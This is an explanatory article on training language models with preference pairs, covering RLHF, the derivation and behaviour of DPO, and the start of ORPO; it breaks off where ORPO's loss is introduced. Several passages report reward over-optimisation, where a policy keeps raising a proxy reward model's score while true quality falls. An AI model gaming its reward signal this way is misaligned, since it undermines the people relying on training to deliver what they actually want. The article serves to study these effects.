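# Direct Preference Optimisation and ORPO: how they work and how they fail in open-ended generation

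## Before 2023: training on human comparisons with a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO, May 2023) and odds-ratio preference optimisation (ORPO, March 2024) are methods for training a language model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one that a judge preferred and one that the judge rejected. Developers apply such methods late in training, when a model can already write fluent text but does not reliably write what people want. Both methods are simple to run, but both have side effects, including longer and less varied answers. The loss of variety matters most in open-ended generation, which covers tasks with many good answers, such as stories, advice and conversation.

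DPO and ORPO grew out of a more laborious procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). DPO optimises the same mathematical objective as RLHF in a different way, so most of the ideas behind it date from before 2023.

### The probability of a response

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the response so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole response is the product of these token probabilities, which Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

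$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}\pi(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $y_t$ its token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ everything before that token. Seen this way, as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, the model goes by the name of policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

If a reply has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, its probability is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08. The product shrinks quickly as replies get longer (200 tokens at 0.5 each give about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹), so researchers use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The natural logs of the three probabilities are −0.69, −1.61 and −0.22, which add up to about −2.53, the log of 0.08.

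Small changes in token probabilities also add up over a response. If training makes each token of a 200-token response 1 per cent more probable, the log-probability of the response rises by 200 × 0.00995, or about 2, and the response becomes roughly seven times as likely.

### Imitating good answers, or comparing answers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the most direct way to change these probabilities. People write good responses to a set of prompts, and training raises the log-probability of those responses.

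Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts and described weaknesses of SFT in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. SFT does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as choosing the wrong synonym. It also raises the probability of every example in the data, including the poor ones. Finally, the model continues text written by a person in training but continues its own text in use, where an early mistake can lead to text unlike any in the examples.

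Someone also has to write the examples, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Many people who could not write a good short story can tell which of two is better. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) argue in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* that comparisons can therefore capture a higher standard of quality than demonstrations do.

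The summarisation results fit that argument. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons over the human-written reference summaries 61 per cent of the time, against 43 per cent for an SFT model ten times its size. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford the obvious control, an SFT model trained on as much high-quality human writing as labellers could have produced in the time they spent on comparisons. Their result therefore shows that comparisons work well, but not that they are the best use of labellers' time.

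### From comparisons to scores

A comparison is not yet something that a model can maximise. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that each response has a hidden score, its reward $r$, and that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

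Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give each response a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A reward difference of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73 per cent chance, and a difference of 2 gives it 88 per cent. The reward difference equals the natural log of the odds, so if 60 per cent of judges prefer A, the odds are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5, and the difference is ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41.

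Only the difference between rewards counts, so adding the same number to the rewards of all responses to a prompt changes nothing. DPO's derivation later relies on this.

A reward model is a network that estimates these scores. Researchers usually take the SFT model, replace the layer that outputs token probabilities with one that outputs a single number, and train it on preference pairs with the loss

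$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. Suppose that six judges in ten prefer A to B. A reward model that scores the two equally has an average loss of 0.693. At a difference of 0.41 the loss falls to its minimum, 0.673. At a difference of 1 it climbs to 0.713, worse than no opinion at all. With enough judgements per pair, then, the loss rewards calibrated confidence.

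Bradley-Terry gives each response a single score, so on open-ended tasks it cannot distinguish a weak shared preference from a strong division in taste. Suppose that sixty readers in a hundred prefer poem A to poem B. They may all find the poems nearly equal and lean slightly towards A, or sixty may love A and forty love B. Bradley-Terry assigns a gap of 0.41 in either case. In the best-known early application, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that their labellers agreed with one another only 72.6 per cent of the time. To save money, they had only one person judge most of the comparisons, so the data could not be used to tell on which prompts tastes divided.

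### The three-stage pipeline

The method goes back at least to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), which fits a reward model to human choices and then trains a language model to score well on it. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to general instructions and produced InstructGPT, a family of models built on GPT-3. Generation and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent of the prompts in their comparison data, so open-ended work was the main use from the start.

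1. **SFT.** About 40 contractors wrote model answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts with such answers.
2. **Reward model.** For some 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine responses each. A ranking of four yields 6 preference pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36. The team trained a 6-billion-parameter reward model on these pairs.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The SFT model wrote responses to 31,000 further prompts, with no human labels, and training pushed it towards responses that the reward model scored highly.

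Labellers preferred the output of the largest InstructGPT model to that of GPT-3 85 per cent of the time. Both models had 175 billion parameters. Labellers also preferred the output of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to that of GPT-3.

### The objective

The third stage does not simply maximise reward. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

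The first term is the expected reward: the average score of responses that the policy itself generates. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, normally the SFT model. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. In this case it is the average, over the policy's own responses, of

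$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

and beta ($\beta$) sets the price of each unit. A small beta allows a large departure.

The 200-token response from earlier, whose tokens each became 1 per cent more likely, has a log ratio of about 2. With beta at 0.1, its reward falls by 0.2, about half the gap that corresponds to a 60 per cent preference. With beta at 1, its reward falls by 2, and few responses would gain enough reward to offset that.

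Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. First, the reward model has learned from a limited range of text, and its scores become unreliable on responses outside that range. Second, the penalty keeps responses varied. It is the only part of the objective that does this, because expected reward alone is highest when the policy puts all its probability on the single top-scoring response to each prompt, even if a hundred others score almost as well. That would be fine for an arithmetic problem, but a request for a bedtime story would produce the same story every time.

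InstructGPT's training worsened its performance on some standard tests, such as reading comprehension. Ouyang and colleagues tried to counter this by raising beta to strengthen the penalty, but the reward fell significantly and performance on those tests did not fully recover. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into this stage worked better.

### What happens when the policy moves too far

Stiennon and colleagues had already found that light optimisation against their reward model improved summaries, as judged by humans, but heavy optimisation made them worse. Eventually, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

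Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect, over-optimisation, systematically. Human labels were too expensive, so a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stood in for human labellers. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which the team used to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against a smaller model and tracked the gold score. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed $R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The curve peaks where $\log d=a/b-1$. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$ and therefore a later peak, and training on more comparisons also helped. The KL penalty did not improve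 the gold score at any given $d$. It acted much like stopping the training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Because a model replaced the human labellers, the experiment also leaves out any gap between what labellers mark as better and what people want.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) tested how much additional data helps, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score grew in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That square root rises by only 40 per cent as the number of comparisons goes from 600 to 300,000. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well in several of the tests, so the exact formula is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in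 Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) showed that overoptimisation also occurs in DPO and its relatives, which do not use a separate reward model.

### Why the pipeline was costly

Ordinary training cannot maximise the objective directly because a response is a sequence of discrete tokens, and no gradient passes from the reward back through the choice of each token. Researchers therefore used reinforcement learning, and the standard algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

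Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *OPPO*, divide a PPO step into generation, scoring and training. First the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts. The reward model then scores them, the reference model supplies the KL penalty, and a further network, the critic, estimates what reward to expect. The difference between the reward obtained and the reward expected is called the advantage. Finally, training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. PPO clips these updates: if the limit is 20 per cent, say, the policy gains nothing more by making a good token over 1.2 times as likely as it was under the previous policy. (This limit applies to each update, while the KL penalty applies to the total distance from the reference model.)

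This method keeps four models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic. The policy and the critic are both being trained, which takes far more memory than running them. *Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the total is over three times the memory needed for SFT. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the estimate was 220 gigabytes, while the graphics processors (GPUs) used in the study held 80 gigabytes each.

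Sampling also took a lot of time and compute. SFT trains on text that already exists, but PPO needs new responses at every step, and a model generates them one token at a time. Santacroce and colleagues timed a version of PPO that trains only a small set of added weights. Each sample took 18.75 seconds, including 17.23 to run the models and 1.52 to update them. Yan and colleagues found that GPUs ran at under 40 per cent of capacity during generation, while a few long responses held up whole batches. Stiennon and colleagues used about 320 GPU-days on reinforcement learning for their 6.7-billion-parameter model.

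Large laboratories could manage this much computation. Ouyang and colleagues reported that the final stage of training their largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days (one is a day's work at 10¹⁵ operations per second). That was twelve times the computation used for SFT, but under 2 per cent of the 3,640 petaflop/s-days used to pretrain GPT-3. It was mainly a problem for groups that started from someone else's pretrained model and didn't have the computing resources for pretraining.

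Training could be unstable, even at large laboratories. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model partly because training one with 175 billion parameters could be unstable. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) attributes PPO's instability to large swings in the average and range of the reward scores, and reports that when the scores were normalised, the model gradually got worse late in training. Santacroce and colleagues found that their standard PPO models learned to repeat their answers on questions from the StackExchange websites, despite several attempts to prevent it. These models did slightly worse than plain SFT in comparisons judged by GPT-4.

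Most of this machinery searches for a policy that maximises the objective. Rafailov and colleagues saw that the best policy for any given reward can be written as a formula, which makes the search unnecessary.

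## May 2023: how DPO turns preference pairs into a training loss

DPO replaces reward modelling and reinforcement learning with a single loss on preference pairs. Rafailov and colleagues subtitled their paper *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model* because the policy also serves as the reward model.

### The best policy for a known reward

Suppose that we already know the reward of every response. For each prompt, we then want the policy $\pi$ that maximises the KL-penalised objective of RLHF:

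$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation. Since $r/\beta$ is the log of $e^{r/\beta}$, the two terms merge into one logarithm:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\Big]$$

This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution. It isn't one, because its values over all responses do not add up to 1. Dividing by their sum fixes that. The sum goes by the name of partition function:

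$$Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad \pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The quantity to minimise is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. The policy has no effect on $Z(x)$, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. It gives each response its probability under the reference model, multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

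Here is how that works for a prompt with only three possible bedtime stories:

| Story | Reference probability | Reward | Best policy, beta 1 | Best policy, beta 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.0 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.53 |

All three stories keep some probability at both settings, so the ideal policy does not always produce the same story. Its variety depends on beta. At 0.01, story C would have more than 99.99 per cent of the probability, although its reward is only slightly higher than B's.

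Rafailov and colleagues took this formula from earlier work. It had been of little direct use for language models because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{940}$ responses of 200 tokens.

### Reading the reward off the policy

Their own step was to turn the formula round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

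The intractable sum is still there, but it depends only on the prompt. Under Bradley-Terry, only the difference between two rewards counts, and both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt. The $Z(x)$ terms therefore cancel:

$$P(y_w\text{ beats }y_l)=\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w)-\beta\log\rho(y_l)\big),\qquad \rho(y)=\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

This holds for the stories. With beta at 0.1, C's probability rose from 0.20 to 0.53 and A's fell from 0.50 to 0.18. Beta times the log of the ratio of new to old probability is 0.097 for C and −0.103 for A. These values differ by 0.2, exactly the difference between the true rewards (0.2 for C and 0 for A). Each value is below the story's true reward by the same 0.103, which is $\beta\log Z$.

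In practice nobody knows the reward or the best policy. What developers have is a set of judgements, so they put the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$ and adjust its parameters $\theta$ to make those judgements as probable as possible. That is the DPO loss, averaged over all preference pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

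The DPO loss is the reward-model loss from the RLHF pipeline, with the implicit reward $\hat r_\theta$ replacing the network's score. The implicit reward is positive if training has made a response more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative if less likely. The margin is the difference between the implicit rewards of the two responses in a pair.

No term in this loss measures KL divergence. Beta has become a scale factor, and it works through the distance that the probabilities must travel to produce a given margin. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, write the end point as a formula. If a share $\alpha$ of judges prefers $y_w$, a perfectly optimised policy satisfies

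$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\Big)^{1/\beta}$$

When 60 per cent of judges prefer one poem to another, the odds in its favour are 1.5. With beta at 1, training should make that poem 1.5 times as likely relative to the other as it was before. With beta at 0.1, a common setting, the factor is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so a mild preference among judges becomes a strong one in the model's output. RLHF with the same beta has the same optimum, so this amplification comes from the objective the two methods share.

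### What a training step does

The gradient of the loss shows how each pair changes the policy:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big]$$

The bracket pushes the log-probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected response down. The factor in front of it is a weight between 0 and 1, the probability that the implicit rewards currently assign to the wrong order. At the start the policy equals the reference model, so all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. Once the margin for a pair reaches 2, its weight is 0.12, and at 4 it is 0.02. A pair with a margin of −2 has a weight of 0.88. Training thus concentrates on the pairs that the implicit reward still orders wrongly. (These include pairs with a mistaken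 label.)

Since the reference model is frozen, it affects the gradient only through this weight. Without the weight, training would keep raising the probability of one response and lowering that of the other indefinitely. Rafailov and colleagues tried this variant, an existing method called unlikelihood training, and it degenerated on summarisation. Its summary of one Reddit post about a relationship was little more than the word "when" repeated. They blame the unconstrained lowering of probabilities, which is plausible because a log-probability has no floor, so lowering the rejected response's probability further always improves the loss. DPO's weight limits this effect but never reaches zero, and on pairs where all judges agree, the ideal margin is infinite. Other researchers had described this weakness by late 2023.

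In pseudocode, the whole algorithm is short:

```
reference = frozen copy of the SFT model
policy    = trainable copy of the SFT model

for each batch of preference pairs (x, y_w, y_l):
    for each pair:
        a = log policy(y_w | x) - log reference(y_w | x)
        b = log policy(y_l | x) - log reference(y_l | x)
        loss = -log(sigmoid(beta * (a - b)))
    average the losses
    update the policy by gradient descent
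```

DPO needs two models in memory, while PPO needs four, and it generates no text during training. Developers can also compute the reference model's log-probabilities once, before training, and then unload that model. By default, Rafailov and colleagues used a beta of 0.1, batches of 64 pairs and a learning rate that rose gradually to one millionth over the first 150 steps. For summarisation, they set beta to 0.5.

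Ideally, the reference model generates the responses in the data. Public datasets often contain responses from a different SFT model, which may not be available. When it isn't, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the preferred responses and use the result as the reference, so that the responses in the data are at least fairly typical of it.

### One pair, worked through

In this example, the reference model assigns a log-probability of −120 to the preferred response and −110 to the rejected one, which makes the rejected response $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely. Beta is 0.1. The table shows the policy's starting point and three places training might move it.

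| | Log-prob., preferred | Log-prob., rejected | Implicit rewards | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −120 | −110 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Small move | −118 | −113 | 0.2 and −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.38 |
| Preferred up | −115 | −125 | 0.5 and −1.5 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| Both down | −130 | −140 | −1.0 and −3.0 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.12 |

In the third row, the preferred response has gained 5 units of log-probability, which makes it about 150 times as likely as at the start. The rejected response has lost 15 units. The implicit rewards are 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 and 0.1 × (−15) = −1.5, so the margin is 2.

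In the last row, the preferred response has lost 10 units, making it 22,000 times less likely than before. The rejected response has lost 30, so the margin is again 2, and the loss and weight are the same as in the row above. DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two changes, so it cannot distinguish these outcomes. The missing probability has gone to responses outside the pair, whose quality nobody judged. In 2024, several groups found that such falls in the preferred response's probability were common.

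In the second row, the loss has dropped by almost a third, yet the rejected response is still about 150 times as likely as the preferred one. Chen and colleagues worked out that if the reference model favours the rejected response by $c$ units of log-probability, the policy ranks the pair correctly only when the loss is at or below $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$, which is 0.313 here.

Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on an Anthropic dataset of human preferences, with three runs per model, and tracked a sample of 1,000 training pairs. When the loss on held-out data was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly. The loss fell mostly because training widened the margin on pairs that were already in the right order.

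Part of this follows from the objective. The optimal policy's odds are the reference model's odds multiplied by a factor that depends on the reward difference. For the pair above, a 60 per cent preference would leave the rejected response about 380 times as likely as the preferred one, down from 22,000 times. Only a preference of more than 73 per cent, which corresponds to a true reward difference of more than 1, would reverse the order. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe more generally, in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, that the RLHF optimum favours the rejected response when the reference model favours it strongly enough.

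Yang and colleagues go too far in concluding from this that DPO and RLHF then have different objectives. If judges' labels vary as Bradley-Terry assumes, the expected DPO loss is lowest exactly at the RLHF optimum, whichever response that optimum favours. They treat each pair's label as fixed, in which case the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Their remedy, which adds a required margin to the loss, may still be useful. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it had a win rate of 32.6 per cent on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of chat requests, compared with 28.9 per cent for DPO.

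However, the optimum explains only a small part of the wrong rankings, and real training runs evidently stop far from it. Chen and colleagues also tested finished models on a dataset in which several people had judged each pair. Zephyr-7B-DPO, an openly available model, gave the preferred response the higher probability in 42 per cent of pairs. With perfect optimisation, it would have done so in 90 to 100 per cent, depending on beta.

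That need not mean they produce bad text. Longer responses have lower probabilities whatever their quality, and preferred responses tend to be longer, so comparing raw probabilities is biased against preferred responses. With probabilities adjusted for length, Zephyr's figure was 54 per cent. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. During training, accuracy and win rate rose together at first, but as the policy moved further from the reference model, accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

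### What the derivation assumes

DPO is equivalent to RLHF when judges' preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the policy can represent the optimum, and there is enough data to determine that optimum.

DPO inherits the Bradley-Terry condition from reward modelling. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, note that the condition is unreasonable when a dataset pools the judgements of many people, as any large dataset must. They still assume it for most of their analysis, as nearly everyone else in the field does.

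Rafailov and colleagues treat two reward functions as equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards lead to the same preferences and the same best policy. Theorem 1 in their paper shows that every family of equivalent rewards contains a function of the form $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ for some policy $\pi$, if $\beta$ is positive and the reference model gives every response a probability above zero. A further proof shows that each family contains only one such function. Replacing the reward model with a policy therefore rules out no pattern of preferences that Bradley-Terry allows.

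The theorem guarantees that the required policy exists, but not that a particular neural network can represent it, that gradient descent will find it, or that a finite set of preference pairs will single it out.

The last of these matters most for open-ended tasks. A dataset might contain two replies to a request for a story, but the policy assigns probabilities to all possible stories. As the worked example showed, very different policies can have the same loss on a pair. RLHF calculates the KL penalty on responses the policy generates during training, so a drift towards strange text raises the penalty. DPO trains on fixed pairs and doesn't evaluate the policy's own responses.

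### When the policy cannot express the optimum

A language model has billions of parameters but vastly more possible responses, so it cannot set the probability of every response independently. Raising the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) analyses what DPO does in that case. Among the implicit rewards that the policy can express, DPO finds the closest match to the true reward, where closeness is measured on the comparisons in the dataset and pairs that judges compared more often count for more. The result therefore depends on which comparisons were collected, even with unlimited comparisons and labels that follow Bradley-Terry perfectly.

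Their example has one prompt and three responses. The true rewards are 1 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C, and the reference model gives each response a probability of one third. The policy has one adjustable parameter, $\theta$, and its probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta}$ for A, $e^{-\theta}$ for B and 1 for C, so it can raise A's probability only by lowering B's.

Suppose almost all the pairs compare A with C. Judges mostly prefer A, correctly, and DPO raises $\theta$ to fit their preferences. This also lowers the probability of B, the best response. With beta at 10, $\theta$ settles near 0.1 and the average reward falls from 1 to about 0.97, so training on good data has made the policy worse than the reference model. RLHF with an accurate reward model would instead lower $\theta$ to about −0.05 and raise the average reward to about 1.02. If most pairs had compared A with B, DPO would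 also have moved $\theta$ in the right direction.

The example has only one parameter, far fewer than a real language model, and the analysis assumes a large beta, which keeps the policy near its starting point. It still shows that more and cleaner data will not always make DPO equal to RLHF. Gopalan and colleagues also propose a fix, AuxDPO, which gives each response in the training data an extra adjustable number. These numbers can account for the part of the reward that the policy cannot express. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general-purpose preference dataset, and tested it on the exam questions of MMLU-Pro. Accuracy was 39.3 per cent with AuxDPO, 27.1 per cent with DPO and 25.4 per cent before training. Exam questions have a single correct answer, so the gain may not carry over to stories or advice.

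Reward models have limits too, and these can tip the comparison the other way. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, worked out all four combinations, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation:

| Can the policy express the optimum? | Can the reward model express the true reward? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | DPO and RLHF are equally good |
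| No | Yes | RLHF is at least as good as DPO |
| Yes | No | DPO is at least as good as RLHF |
| No | No | Either can win; they tie if both can express the same rewards |

They checked the pattern on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), treating an existing harmlessness scorer as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by freezing all but its last layers. As predicted, RLHF did better with the weak policy and DPO did better with the weak reward model. DPO still did worse than RLHF in the weak-policy case even though its runs used fresh samples from the policy instead of fixed pairs.

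Which row describes real systems? Shi and colleagues argue that the policy usually has the harder task, even when it is the same size as the reward model. A reward model only has to score a finished response. A policy chooses one token at a time, and its best probabilities are

$$\pi^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;e^{q^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})/\beta}$$

For the last token, $q^*$ is the reward of the response. For every earlier token, it is a kind of average of the reward over all the ways the reference model might continue. After the opening sentence of a story, the policy's probabilities must therefore already reflect the quality of every story that could follow. The true reward may depend on only a few features of the text, but this average also depends on everything the reference model might write.

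The harder target also takes more data to learn. Shi and colleagues built a two-token task in which only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward. With $n$ comparisons, a reward model that exploits this sparsity has an error of the order of $(k\log d)/n$, while DPO's error is at least of the order of $d/n$. In a test on 1,000 to 9,000 real preference pairs, a separate reward model beat DPO's implicit reward as the number of pairs fell.

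Swamy and colleagues reached a similar result by a different route. They proved that DPO and RLHF arrive at the same policy when the policy and the reward model can express the same set of rewards and the optimum can be reached. They then tried to reproduce those conditions on Reddit summaries, starting the policy and the reward model from the same Pythia checkpoint and training them on the same data. The separate reward model predicted held-out human preferences most accurately. Scoring summaries by the policy's log-probabilities was less accurate, and scoring them by those log-probabilities relative to the reference model's, as DPO does, was less accurate still.

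Their preferred explanation is that summaries are easier to judge than to write. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy. They say this hypothesis held up best in their tests, but they don't claim to have proven it. If it is right, DPO should be at the greatest disadvantage on tasks where judging is much easier than writing, probably including fiction.

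### The original experiments

These doubts came later, and the first results strongly favoured DPO. Rafailov and colleagues tested it on three tasks they describe as open-ended, using models of up to 6 billion parameters.

In the film review experiment, the policy, GPT-2 Large, received the first two to eight tokens of an IMDb review and had to continue it in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward. The team sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and formed all six pairs from each set, which gave 150,000 pairs for the classifier to label. Having the true reward let them check how well each method optimised the shared objective. They made 22 training runs with different methods and settings, including four values of beta from 0.05 to 5, and recorded average reward and KL divergence every 100 steps.

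DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence. It beat even a version of PPO that received the classifier's true scores, so it must have been the better optimiser in this setting, where the reward had one simple dimension. A weak reward model, the reason Shi and colleagues give for DPO beating RLHF here, therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

For the second task, summarisation, the team used Reddit posts and human comparisons collected by Stiennon and colleagues, and started from a fine-tuned version of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 compared each summary with one written by a person. Results depended on the sampling temperature, which controls randomness. At 0 the model always picks the most probable token, and at 1 it samples from its unaltered probabilities. At temperature 0, DPO won about 61 per cent of comparisons and PPO won 57 per cent, its best result.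 As the temperature rose, PPO's win rate could drop to the level of the original GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less. This is useful for anyone who wants varied output, because raising the temperature is the simplest way to get it.

The two policies also summarised news articles, a kind of text neither had trained on. At temperature 0, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones in 36 per cent of comparisons, and PPO's did so in 26 per cent.

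Since GPT-4 was the judge, the team checked its judgements against people's. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries, at temperature 0.25, to PPO's best ones 58 per cent of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 47 per cent of the time when asked simply which summary was better, and 54 per cent when the question also mentioned conciseness. With the simple question, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, so the main results use the question that mentions conciseness. In this comparison GPT-4 agreed with individual raters 67 per cent of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with one another (65 per cent).

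**Dialogue.** The third task used Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 conversations, each of which ends with a preferred and a rejected reply. Requests ranged from astrophysics to relationship advice. No SFT model was available, so the team fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B on the preferred replies and used it as the reference. GPT-4 then compared new replies with the preferred ones in the test data, and DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose replies beat them. It did about as well as sampling 128 replies and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest, which is far too slow for everyday use.

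There was no proper comparison with PPO on this task. The team tried one publicly available PPO model but found no prompt or temperature that made it outperform the untrained Pythia, so they used the best of 128 as a rough substitute. The judging also had weaknesses. When a user asked for help with an essay on the American civil rights movement, the preferred reply in the dataset asked what the essay was about. DPO's reply was a long summary that ran until it hit the length limit and wrongly stated that African Americans were then the dominant ethnic group in the United States. GPT-4 judged DPO's reply more helpful because it was more detailed.

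DPO's win rate on dialogue peaked fairly early in training and then fell slightly. Rafailov and colleagues asked whether this was over-optimisation, a problem previously known in policies trained against a separate reward model. They left open both this question and whether DPO would work on models much larger than 6 billion parameters.

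## March 2024: how ORPO combines fine-tuning and preference training

DPO removed the reward model and reinforcement learning but kept two training stages, SFT followed by training on preference pairs. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, proposed doing both at once. ORPO starts from a pretrained model and uses no reference model. It raises the probability of the preferred response, as SFT does, and adds a penalty that grows as the rejected response becomes more probable relative to the preferred one.

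### What fine-tuning does to rejected responses

The method grew out of an observation about SFT. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small pretrained model, on the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, the Anthropic conversations that Rafailov and colleagues had also used. Hong's team tracked the probabilities of both the preferred responses and the rejected ones, which the model never trained on. The two probabilities rose together, and the rejected response was sometimes more probable than the preferred one.

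The SFT loss explains why. At each position, it raises the probability of the example's next token, and other tokens become less likely because the probabilities must add up to 1. A rejected response is a different text, with different words leading up to each token, so the loss doesn't directly lower its probability. Much of what the model learns from the examples is also general, such as how an assistant addresses a user, and applies to rejected responses too.

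A rise in the rejected response's probability is not bad in itself, because OPT-350M had no training as an assistant and even a rejected reply may be better than what it would have written before. The problem is that SFT alone does little to separate the chosen and rejected responses. Hong and colleagues concluded that a mild penalty on the rejected response during SFT would be enough to separate them.

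### The loss

ORPO measures each response by its length-normalised probability, the geometric mean of its token probabilities:

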